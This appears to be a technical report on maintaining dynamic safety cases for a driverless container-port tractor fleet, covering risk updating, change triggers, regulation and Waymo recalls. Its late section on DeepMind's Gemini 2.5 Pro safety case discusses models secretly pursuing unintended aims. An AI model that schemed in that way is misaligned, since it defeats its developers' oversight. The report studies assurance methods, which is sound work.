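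Targets can change what people report. *Safety Performance Indicators*, guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that indicators with no bearing on safety draw attention away from what does affect it and leave management driven by numbers. Even a relevant indicator can become unreliable if managers reward a low count. A foreman whose bonus depends on few near misses may record one as a routine stop. A campaign to encourage reporting raises the count even though the yard is as safe as before. The port should count events automatically where it can, keep bonuses separate from the counts, and compare workers' reports with the logs. If the logs show as much late braking as before but reports of near misses halve, people have probably stopped reporting some of them.

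## Updating the risk estimate and the safety case

When an alarm suggests that a figure has changed, someone at the port has to put the new figure into the risk estimate, calculate how much the total has changed, and correct every claim in the safety case that relied on the old figure. Denney and Pai show how to do this for their self-taxiing aircraft. Their illustrative numbers don't describe a real aircraft, but they are detailed enough to check.

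### The taxiing example

A neural network is steering an aircraft as it taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. If something hides the centreline markings, the network may misjudge the aircraft's position and steer it off the side of the runway. One barrier disengages the network when its position estimate is wrong, and another applies emergency braking if the aircraft still strays too far.

Disengagement worked in 24 of the 32 flight tests mentioned earlier. Denney and Pai write this as Beta(24, 8), a probability distribution for the barrier's unknown success rate. The two parameters act as counts of successes and failures, and the mean is 24/32, or 0.75. The operator then relaxes the barrier, and it fails in 4 of the next 10 operations. Bayesian updating of a beta distribution only requires adding the new counts to the old ones, which gives Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714.

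They also revise the probability that something hides the markings, which starts at 10 in 200, or 5%. They reason that the markings must have been hidden on the four occasions when the barrier failed, which raises the probability to 14 in 210, or 6.7%. They then put both new means into the risk model and divide the result by the approved baseline to get the risk ratio.

| Stage | Chance of leaving the runway, per taxi operation | Risk ratio | Risk category |
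|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | Low |
| Network disengages later | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.49 | Low |
| Emergency braking also starts later | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 | Medium |

The categories come from a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks into bands of likelihood and severity. After the first change, the estimate is 50% higher but still in the same band, so a manager who looked only at the category would miss the increase. After the second change, the aircraft would leave the runway about once in 4,200 operations. At that rate, an airport would still have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an accident.

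Denney and Pai give the last ratio as about 10, which compares the new figure with the one after the first change. But they define the ratio relative to the approved baseline, which makes it 15.

The baseline is also 16 times their example target of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per operation, although they assume it is acceptable. It is 60% above even the looser figure of 1 × 10⁻⁵ that they allow for this scenario. The mismatch does not affect the updating method, but it shows why an analyst should compare the number itself with the target, because the label "low" hides the problem.

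Another difficulty is that Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failed disengagement as six successes, although a barrier can succeed only when it is needed. If the barrier was needed in all ten operations, the markings were hidden ten times, not four, and if it was needed in only four, it failed every time. Most of the modelled risk seems to come through hidden markings, so multiplying the changes in the probabilities of hidden markings and barrier failure gives a rough check. Denney and Pai's counts give a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 2.2 if the barrier was needed ten times and 1.8 if it was needed four times. The port should likewise count a scanner success only when the detector has missed a person, or in a test with a dummy.

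The calculation uses only the means of the distributions. Under the Beta(30, 12) distribution, the barrier's success rate lies between about 0.57 and 0.84 with 95% probability, so its failure rate is uncertain by a factor of nearly three. Denney and Pai plan to carry this uncertainty through to the final risk. They have not yet explored how conservative Bayesian inference could fit into their framework.

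### Giving old data less weight

Adding the counts is correct if the success rate is fixed and the tests represent real use, but drift changes the success rate. In the example, the barrier's recent success rate was 0.6, but the 32 older tests, which were run before the operator relaxed the barrier, raise the estimate to 0.714.

An analyst can reduce the influence of old tests by scaling down their counts before adding the new ones. At a quarter of their weight, the old tests give Beta(6, 2), which has the same mean but a wider spread. Adding six successes and four failures gives Beta(12, 6), with a mean of 0.667. The estimated failure rate is then one in three, compared with two in seven if the old tests keep their full weight.

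Discounting the earlier data makes the estimate noisier. It is now based on the equivalent of 18 operations instead of 42, and its standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 0.11. The analyst also needs a reason to discount. The new data are weak evidence of a change, because a barrier that still failed a quarter of the time would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten operations. The operator is known to have relaxed the barrier, which is a better reason.

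When nobody knows whether or when a change occurred, the port can give all its past test results slightly less weight each month. Suppose the scanner failed 20 of 2,000 dummy tests before approval, and the port runs another 200 tests a month. Technicians then shorten the stopping distance, and the failure rate jumps from 1% to 5%, which brings the port's risk up to its limit. If each month's tests produce exactly ten failures, the estimates change as follows.

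| | Keep the full record | Keep 70% of its weight each month | Keep 50% each month | Use only the latest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after 1 month | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Estimate after 3 months | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Estimate after 12 months | 3.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Typical random error if the rate stays at 1% | 0.15 points | 0.30 points | 0.41 points | 0.70 points |

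If the port used the full record to estimate the failure rate, the estimate would still be more than a third too low after a year. An estimate based on only the latest month would respond at once, but it could easily put a healthy scanner's failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 1.7%.

To choose a weight, the analyst should first decide how large a change the port has to notice and how soon. If the port can wait three months for clear signs of a fivefold rise, keeping 70% is reasonable. The analyst can then replay old records with several weights and see which would have best predicted each following month's failures. This works only if the failure rate changed during those records, since a steady rate will always make the weight that keeps the most old data look best. The port should fix the weight before looking at the new results, so that a manager can't adjust it to get a preferred estimate.

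It can also run a slow-updating estimate alongside a fast-updating one and investigate when they diverge. With either method, a known change calls for a larger discount than the routine one. For example, after a technician alters the stopping distance, the old test results may deserve almost no weight.

Discounting also reduces the weight of old failures. If data keep 70% of their weight each month, failures in February's snow have less than 6% of their original weight by October, just before the snow returns. The port should therefore keep separate estimates for snow and wet nights, and discount each one only when new data for that condition arrive.

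Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) give a simpler rule in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*. If an event has occurred *m* times in *N* missions, the analyst expects *km*/*N* occurrences in the next *k* missions. If the actual count is higher than expected, the analyst adds the new data to the old. Otherwise, the estimate stays the same. Suppose the port's detector has missed 10 workers in 10,000 encounters. The analyst expects two misses in the next 2,000 encounters. If the detector misses five, the estimate rises to 15 in 12,000, or 1.25 in 1,000.

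The rule is easy to apply, but it leaves out good periods. Even if nothing has changed, chance will push the count above two in about a third of periods, and the estimate will rise each time. When the detector really has become worse, the old data dilute the evidence of it, as in the taxiing example.

### Following the risk ratio over time

A series of risk ratios can show a trend that is not visible in any single update. Denney and Pai suggest fitting a straight line to the series and using its slope as an indicator of practical drift. They also see the ratio as a partial answer to doubts about absolute figures for very rare events, because it measures only relative change.

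The port's limit is five times its baseline, so its risk ratio must stay below 5. Suppose the ratio is 1.0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 in four successive quarters. It is growing by about 30% a quarter, and at that pace it will reach 5 in just over three more quarters. A straight line through the same points would not reach 5 for about seven. The port's figures multiply together, so steady increases in several of them produce this kind of accelerating growth. An analyst should therefore fit the line to the logarithm of the ratio.

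The denominator must stay fixed, like the reference images for a shift detector. If it is reset each year, a risk that doubles annually will always show a reassuring ratio of 2. Anyone who approves a new baseline should keep the original on record beside it.

### When a new scenario appears

Updating can correct the numbers in a risk model but can't add a missing branch. Denney and Pai exclude changes to the model's structure, such as replacing a barrier. Denney and colleagues list barrier replacement and dependencies between barriers as future extensions. Both matter at the port, where the risk was 11 times as high when a tenth of the detector's misses came from a cause it shared with the scanner.

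Updating the risk estimate automatically can hide a new scenario by attributing it to an old one. Suppose that, after the restart update described earlier, a stopped tractor moves off towards a mechanic who is below the scanner's beam. The scanner works as designed, and the fault lies in a restart that the event tree does not contain. But the software that updates the estimate might record a scanner failure and slightly raise the scanner's failure rate.

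The analyst should first leave the event out of the existing counts and find out what happened. If no branch describes it, the analyst adds one with its own initiating event and only the barriers that could have helped. The port then needs a provisional rate for the event. If the restart occurred in the first two weeks after the update, the fleet had run about 11,500 hours, which suggests roughly 9 × 10⁻⁵ restarts per hour. One event is far too few to measure a rate, but even if only 1 in 100 such restarts killed someone, the new branch would add 9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, almost twice the limit for the whole fleet. The port should therefore disable the restart function without waiting for better data.

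The new branch has no risk ratio of its own because its baseline was zero, so the analyst has to compare the new total with the old total. The analyst should also look for related scenarios, such as a tractor restarting while a technician is cleaning its scanner, and for the controls that might prevent them. The port needs an indicator for the new branch, such as the number of restarts that no person has confirmed.

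Such a change forces others in the safety case's requirements, evidence and argument. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a ripple effect. Here, engineers would need to revise the hazard list, the maintenance procedure, the test plan and the claim that the scanner protects people near a stopped tractor. Links between documents help an engineer find these items, but someone still has to judge what each one should now contain.

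### What can update automatically and what needs a person

Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the dynamic safety case in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). Engineers revise the evidence and argument in a dynamic safety case as operating data arrive, so that they can manage risk before an accident exposes it. As part of this, they identify where the argument is uncertain and analyse operating data to update confidence in the affected claims. They also link monitoring to specific changes in the argument, some of which software can make and others of which are assigned to people.

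The table applies this division to the port.

| Part of the safety case | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Count events and compare them with thresholds | Check that the events still mean the same thing |
| Probabilities in the risk model | Add new data and recalculate the total | Choose the weight of old data and look for shared causes |
| Claims | Mark a claim as doubtful when its indicator crosses a threshold | Find out why, and decide whether to change the claim or the tractor |
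| Test evidence | Rerun recorded encounters on a new detector | Judge whether the recordings still represent the yard |
| List of hazards | Flag events that match no known scenario | Describe the new scenario and add it to the model |
| Acceptance of the risk | Display the estimate beside the limit | Take responsibility for the decision |

Software can easily recalculate a known quantity, but whether that quantity still describes the yard depends on facts outside the model, so that judgment is harder to automate. In the framework of imagined and observed worlds, a person has to decide which of the two is wrong when software shows that they differ.

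Denney and colleagues show how software can mark claims green for high confidence, orange for uncertainty and red for very low confidence. A parent claim is green only if all its supporting claims are green. Under a strict rule, one red supporting claim turns the parent red. Under a permissive rule, it does so only if no other supporting claim is green. In the slides, the permissive rule assigns no colour to a parent with one red and one green supporting claim. The strict rule is the sensible choice where every supporting claim is necessary, as with the port's limits on encounters and scanner failures.

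*ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems around an assurance case, leaves practitioners to decide which parts should become dynamic. It allows automated evaluation to report whether the assurance case is still valid, but not to control the system. The system can use that report to return to a safe state. For the tractors, this keeps a mistake in the safety case software from interfering with the brakes, but a red claim doesn't make anyone safer until a person or a separate control acts on it.

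Another tool, nLoop, keeps a "live" safety case linked to new evidence. According to *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop*, developers and operators can use an invalidated claim as feedback and update the system to restore its safety. Each update produces a new version of the system, and the port must then reassess how much of the old evidence applies.

### Revising confidence with subjective logic

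A large test record can make a Bayesian estimate slow to react. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues) departs from Bayesian updating so that confidence in a claim drops as soon as an indicator shows a violation.

Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is the remainder. A claim with no evidence is therefore entirely uncertain, and uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. By contrast, an ordinary probability of 0.5 could come from no tests or from 1,000 tests split evenly for and against the claim.

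Herd, Kelly and colleagues tested the method on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty below 0.001. They added some uncertainty because the test images might not be representative. During operation, a monitor examined ten camera frames at a time and recorded a violation for each frame in which the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones.

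The method first combines the new observations with the old opinion. It then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Suppose two frames in a window of ten are violations. Adding eight successes and two failures to the original counts would lower the average success rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%. The window's own disbelief is 2/12. If the method moved that fraction of the belief in the claim to disbelief, belief would fall from 0.96 to about 0.80. Later windows without violations would gradually restore it.

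This makes the method useful as an alarm, but its result does not estimate how often the detector fails. An analyst who put a failure rate of 20% into the risk model would overstate the risk. The penalty also applies to violations that the safety case already allows for. The port's detector is expected to miss about six workers a year at its approved rate, and each miss would reduce confidence even though the original estimate was still correct.

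The researchers ran the tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they knew the position of every cone. On a real road, the monitor would need another way to find out what the detector had missed. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent. Consecutive camera frames usually show the same cones, so uncertainty shrinks too quickly. Herd, Kelly and colleagues suggest raising uncertainty again as evidence ages, but leave the rules to future work. The port would have to choose a weight, as with Bayesian updating.

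### Updating arguments from formal verification

Formal verification checks mathematically whether a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every situation the model allows. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) connects these checks to the safety argument, so that when a result changes, the claims that depend on it change too.

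Their example is an inspection robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. They use RoboChart, a modelling language, to check logical properties, such as whether each radiation reading leads to the correct speed command. They use a program called PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden area.

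When an engineer saves a revised list of properties, a software plug-in reruns PRISM and generates a new argument. The argument contains one claim for each property, linked to the property's formula and result. Engineers still have to manually link the RoboChart results and insert the labels that would connect claims to monitors. Abeywickrama and colleagues intend software to handle low-impact claims while people review the high-stakes ones.

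This could prevent a common error, in which an engineer repeats an analysis but forgets to correct the safety case, but it doesn't ensure that the model is accurate. A proof that the tractor's software always sends a brake command when the scanner reports an obstacle does not cover an obstacle that the scanner misses. PRISM's results also depend on the probabilities that engineers enter. If wet nights become more common, the port has to measure the new miss rate and enter it before the regenerated argument can be right. The plug-in appears to respond only when someone saves the list of properties, so an engineer who changes only a probability in the model might also have to save that list to trigger the update.

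### Trials so far and the limits for AI systems

Denney and Pai note that people in aviation already track hazards and measure safety performance during operation, and use the results to manage risk. Automatically revising an autonomous machine's safety case is much less mature. Denney and Pai's prototype can import data from simulations or outside sensors, but the taxiing figures are assumed. The cone detector ran only in simulation. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their framework that engineers use before deployment, and the nuclear robot is an illustrative scenario. No published trial appears to have shown that automatic revision reduced accidents in a working fleet, or even that it detected drift sooner than engineers reviewing the same data.

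It is also unclear how engineers would use these tools. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, a thesis from the University of Victoria, notes that little is known about the adoption of methods for assessing confidence in a safety case. Ratiu and colleagues found broad agreement that engineers should monitor the safety cases of autonomous systems, but they found no published argument pattern devoted to doing this with runtime monitors.

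Some AI systems would be harder to cover in a safety case than a tractor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and identified features that conventional safety cases handle badly. Developers may discover what a large model can do only after training or deploying it, so the original hazard list could not have included those abilities. Many tasks have no agreed correct answer against which to count failures. An outside supplier may also change a model without telling the company that uses it, which invalidates evidence from the earlier version.

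Some of these limits matter more to the port than others. Whether a worker stood in front of a tractor is a matter of fact, so the port can count misses if it has independent evidence, such as a separate camera. A detector with one narrow task is also less likely than a general-purpose model to acquire unexpected abilities. Unannounced changes are the greater danger. If the developer builds the detector on another company's model, the port needs a contract that forbids unannounced updates, in addition to the version check already in its register of assumptions.

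Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release and give too little attention to decisions made during its development and later use. Developers in effect call a model safe because they found no problem at release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, where testing is only one part of a safety argument that starts with the design.

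They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Automation does not remove this danger and could make it harder to notice. When every claim on the port's screen is green, the tractors may be safe, but it may also be that nobody has added an indicator for restarts, or that the logs omit the people both devices missed. Engineers should test the updating process by feeding it records with known faults, such as a scanner that fails five times as often, and checking which claims change colour and how long they take.

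## Deciding whether a changed system may keep operating

When a figure, an assumption or a scenario has changed, someone has to decide whether the tractors keep working. The port can continue as before, restrict the operation, roll back to an earlier version or stop. Managers should agree the conditions for each choice in advance, because it is hard to choose anything but continuing while a ship is waiting.

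### Classifying the change

The port should decide who approves a change by asking which hazards, constraints, figures and assumptions it could affect, rather than how large it is. A one-line edit to a table of speeds can matter more than months of work on the scheduling software.

| What the change can affect | Example | Who approves it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the safety case | A new layout for the monthly charging report | The port's safety manager | The manager records the reason |
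| Only what an approved plan already covers | Retraining with more winter images | An independent assessor | The detector passes every test in the plan |
| A figure in the risk estimate | A route planner that sends tractors past the canteen | The regulator | The analyst recalculates the total |
| The hazards, a guard or the operating domain | Restarting without a person, new scanner firmware, a second terminal | The regulator | The analyst repeats the hazard analysis |

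The person who proposes a change should not classify it alone, since a developer who wants to release soon has a reason to choose the first row. Changes such as a wet winter or a new short cut across the yard never reach an approver because nobody proposes them, so the port needs triggers to detect them.

### What each action can and cannot do

Restricting the operation works when someone can say where or when the danger arises. The port can then lower the speed, close a route or suspend work on wet nights while engineers look for the cause.

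Rolling back is often the quickest repair for a bad release, because the previous version has already been in service. But its old faults return with it, and its service record comes from the yard as it was then. A rollback won't fix problems caused by a change in the weather or in people's habits. The developer should rehearse the rollback, because an old detector may not work with newer maps or settings.

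Stopping the tractors removes their risk, but the containers still have to move. Suppose human-driven tractors would replace the driverless ones and cause 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour. Stopping the driverless fleet when its estimated risk had doubled to 2 × 10⁻⁷ would raise the expected number of deaths. The port should therefore estimate the risk of the replacement before it needs one.

### Triggers fixed in advance

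The port's limit is a risk ratio of 5, or five times the approved baseline. The thresholds below are judgements about the hypothetical port.

| Trigger | Action | Who acts | When normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk ratio reaches 1.5 | Continue, but accept no optional updates | Safety engineer | Someone has found and recorded the cause |
| The risk ratio reaches 2.5 | Restrict: lower the speed and suspend work on wet nights | Yard manager | The ratio has stayed below 1.5 for three months |
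| The risk ratio reaches 5 | Stop driverless work | Yard manager | The regulator agrees |
| Late braking triggers an alarm within a month of a release | Roll back | Developer, on the port's order | A corrected release passes all tests |
| An assumption in the register fails | Take the action agreed in the register | The assumption's owner | The assumption holds again, or a revised safety case no longer needs it |
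| An event matches no scenario in the risk model | Disable the function involved, or stop the fleet if nobody can isolate it | Control room supervisor | The regulator has approved an analysis that covers the event |
| Monitoring data stop for 48 hours | Restrict tractors to fenced routes | Control room supervisor | Data return and someone has explained the gap |

The restriction starts at 2.5 because the estimate is uncertain. If the true risk could be twice the estimate, a fleet with a ratio of 2.5 may already have reached the limit. The early threshold also leaves time to act. At the 30% quarterly growth in the earlier example, the ratio would take about eight months to rise from 2.5 to 5.

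Triggers on separate figures would not be enough. In the earlier example of more crossings, a wet winter and a shorter stopping distance, the changes give ratios of 1.5, 2 and 2, none of which alone would lead the port to restrict the fleet. Together they give a ratio of 6, at which the port would stop the fleet. When several triggers apply, the port should take the most severe action.

Normal work resumes at a lower ratio than the one that triggered the restriction, so that the fleet does not switch back and forth around a single threshold. If managers want to override a trigger, the port should require a written reason and report each override to the regulator, because repeated overrides are a form of practical drift.

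### How sectors handle change

Regulators in other sectors have divided changes into those a manufacturer may make under an existing approval and those that need a new one. The table shows these divisions as of December 2026.

| Rules | What an approval can cover in advance | What needs fresh approval or assessment | Is a numerical risk estimate required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Changes the manufacturer foresaw and assessed | An unplanned change that creates a hazard or raises a risk and calls for certain new protective measures | No |
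| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Changes to a learning system that the provider set out in the first assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | No, though providers must declare accuracy |
| US medical devices | Changes described in an authorised plan | Significant changes outside the plan | No, though the plan needs measurable test criteria |
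| Civil aviation | Minor changes, which an approved design organisation may accept itself | Major changes to the design | For equipment failures, yes; for software errors, no |
| IEC 61508 | Nothing, because it is a standard and grants no approvals | Each modification needs an impact analysis and renewed work on the affected stages | For random hardware failures, yes; for software errors, no |
| US roads, federal rules | Nothing, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles | No update, but a safety defect requires a recall | No |
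| EU roads | Updates that leave the approved characteristics unchanged | Updates that affect those characteristics | The rules suggest a figure but do not impose it |

The Machinery Regulation would matter most to a European port. It requires a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products, to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, interpret this phrase as covering only systems that keep learning in use. On that reading, the requirement would apply to the nightly retuned detector but not to a frozen detector that the developer replaces every month, even though twelve monthly replacements could change the tractors' behaviour as much as a year of nightly retuning. Devices that detect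 people are a separate category and may also need outside assessment where no harmonised standard exists.

Until July 2026, such an assessment could also bring AI in machinery under the AI Act's high-risk rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery to a different part of the Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should no longer need a separate AI Act assessment. Manufacturers may still face similar duties, because the European Commission can add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, as Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy explains in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For other high-risk AI, the duties start in stages, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Developers will therefore have the Act's rule on substantial modification as guidance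 before it binds most of them.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of December 2024 offers the most direct model for monthly retraining. It describes a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer lists the intended modifications, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the agency has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A tractor developer could use a similar plan to retrain on winter images, with a maximum miss rate for each group of people the detector must recognise. Automatic restarting would fall outside the plan because it adds a function.

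Aviation regulators are more cautious about systems that learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers have frozen before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Neither document provides a way to approve a detector that changes every night.

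IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allows modifications but requires engineers to analyse their effect on safety. At the three higher of its four safety levels, its software tables advise against using AI to correct faults or letting software reconfigure itself. IET guidance adds that engineers should retest changed models against the original pass criteria and reassess risk as conditions change. Wiggins and Hume's *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety* notes that a system that learns in use may also change how often it calls on the safety system. The assumed demand rate may then stop being valid, even if the safety system itself stays the same.

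International guidance specific to AI is still developing. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes methods and risk factors, and standards committees planned to follow it in 2026 with TS 22440, which would set preliminary requirements. Wolny and colleagues note that neither document uses safety cases, and that machinery makers rarely write them. A port that wants a dynamic safety case will therefore find little help in its own industry's standards.

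In Europe, vehicle manufacturers must check before each update whether it affects a characteristic that the authorities approved. Makers of fully automated vehicles must also monitor them in service and report safety-critical events. The EU's 2022 rules for these vehicles give an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour, the same as the port's baseline. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires crash reports and can investigate defects, but it does not approve updates before release, although some states require operating permits.

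None of these rules allows a retrained model to be approved on an overall risk figure alone, which is sensible given how widely expert estimates differ. The port's regulator can use the risk ratio to decide when to intervene, but should rely on tests and constraints to decide what may return to service.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis drove past American school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms out, when other traffic must wait. Waymo gives its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and the fifth-generation driving software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release.

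The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the feature could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so a review of only the changed prediction code could easily have missed the danger.

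Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a bus before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers recognised its significance only later. In October they investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records an investigation opened on 17 October after media reports.

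On 30 October a Waymo safety committee approved a software fix outside the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus, and it included other improvements around school buses. Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, and by then every affected car had the fix. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

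The last car was updated eight weeks after the first known event, and more than five of those weeks passed before the decision to release the fix. The recall report describes neither a rollback nor a restriction around school buses during that time. A rollback might have brought back problems that the August release had solved, but keeping the cars off bus routes at school times would not have required new software.

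The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November after Waymo's update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives a total of 23 by late January. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were using the buses. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop or continue operating, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

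A person contributed to at least one later incident. The US accident investigator NTSB reports that on 12 January 2026 a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a query from a car, which then passed the school bus. Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented that mistake. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

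The incident counts do not show whether the cars were worse than human drivers. Waymo said its updated cars outperformed people around school buses and encountered the buses thousands of times a week. To check the claim, an outsider would need the number of violations per encounter for each software version, which nobody appears to have published.

Waymo acted faster in another case. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from places where they might encounter a flooded higher-speed road. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May. It also restricted freeway driving after problems around construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report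 26E035* (2026). It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

These restrictions are the better model for the port because they reduced exposure before engineers finished a repair. The date of a formal recall is a poor measure of how quickly a company acts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows that, after collisions with gates and chains, Waymo had installed an improved software release on every car by 26 December 2024 but did not decide on a recall until May 2025.

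### What the operating site has to change

A decision to restrict or roll back a changed system works only if people at the site can carry it out. *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) examines what an autonomous system adds to a site's safety management system, the processes and habits an organisation uses to keep its work safe. The paper assumes that the site already has a safety management system and that the supplier provides a general safety case for the machine. The site then has to adapt both the management system and the safety case to local conditions.

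They want a written protocol for over-the-air updates that covers the whole fleet, any period when tractors run different versions, and the removal of an unwanted update. The site may also need rules on when an update becomes active and a separate area for testing it. At the port, five tractors with a new release might brake later than the other 45. A worker used to the old braking could misjudge them, so the port should mark the five clearly or keep them on a fenced route.

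Staff need to know which functions are active. McDermid and Parsons recommend regular briefings where frequent updates change the machine's behaviour. They also recommend giving staff a way to report problems and hear what happened as a result. For the restart function, the port would have to brief mechanics and cleaners before the update, because a tractor that used to stay still until someone pressed a button might now move by itself.

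Before anyone cleans, charges or repairs a machine, someone has to disable its autonomy and confirm that it is off. After an accident, emergency crews may need independent confirmation, and nobody should be able to switch the autonomy back on remotely by mistake. The site's procedures can create new design requirements for the developer, because the machine has to be able to report its state.

The port's contract with the developer should state how quickly engineers will respond, who can order a rollback and who receives the data. After an incident, staff must preserve the software version, settings and data of the tractor and the yard's equipment before an update overwrites them. Otherwise, investigators may examine a system that has changed since the incident.

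McDermid and Parsons advise a full review once the site has made these additions, because new procedures may conflict with old ones. They describe a framework still under development and do not test whether sites that adopt it have fewer accidents. The framework is useful to the port because it identifies work that neither the developer nor the regulator can do from a distance.

### A safety case without a risk target

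Developers of general-purpose AI face the same decisions with less experience to draw on. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety case set no numerical targets for reducing risk and gave no numerical summary of the remaining risk. It also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident.

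Without a target, a reader cannot tell how strong the evidence needs to be, or whether a later model has crossed a limit. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors within four months, but it did not tie this period to anything measurable. The reviewers were particularly concerned because developers try to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but could also undermine the claim that it cannot scheme.

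Barrett and colleagues want such a safety case to state that someone must reassess it after a model update, a jump in measured capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. They also want it to state which versions, uses and levels of capability its argument covers. The port's table already deals with updates and new behaviour. It should add news from elsewhere, such as a fatal accident at another port that uses the same detector, and an expiry date in case nobody notices a trigger.

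The reviewers' criticism of the missing targets is sound, but setting a target would be easier than meeting it. The reviewers declined to quantify the strength of DeepMind's evidence because this required highly subjective judgements. The port can count encounters with workers, but nobody has a comparable count of the times a model could have schemed. DeepMind gave the reviewers only limited help, and they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They also acknowledge that unpublished supporting analyses may exist.

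### Approving every change, or repairing faults quickly

One argument for requiring approval of every change is that people are bad at judging which changes are harmless. Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty configuration update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. At Waymo, new predictions altered how an old feature behaved around school buses. A rule that exempts small or routine changes relies on the same judgement that failed in such cases. Small increases in risk can also build up unnoticed unless the approver compares every release with the original baseline as well as with the previous release.

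However, approval takes time, and a known fault stays in service until its fix is approved. The review of DeepMind's safety case took three months. If approving each of the port's monthly releases took as long, two more would be ready before the first was approved. The developer would probably combine them into larger releases, which are harder to analyse and roll back.

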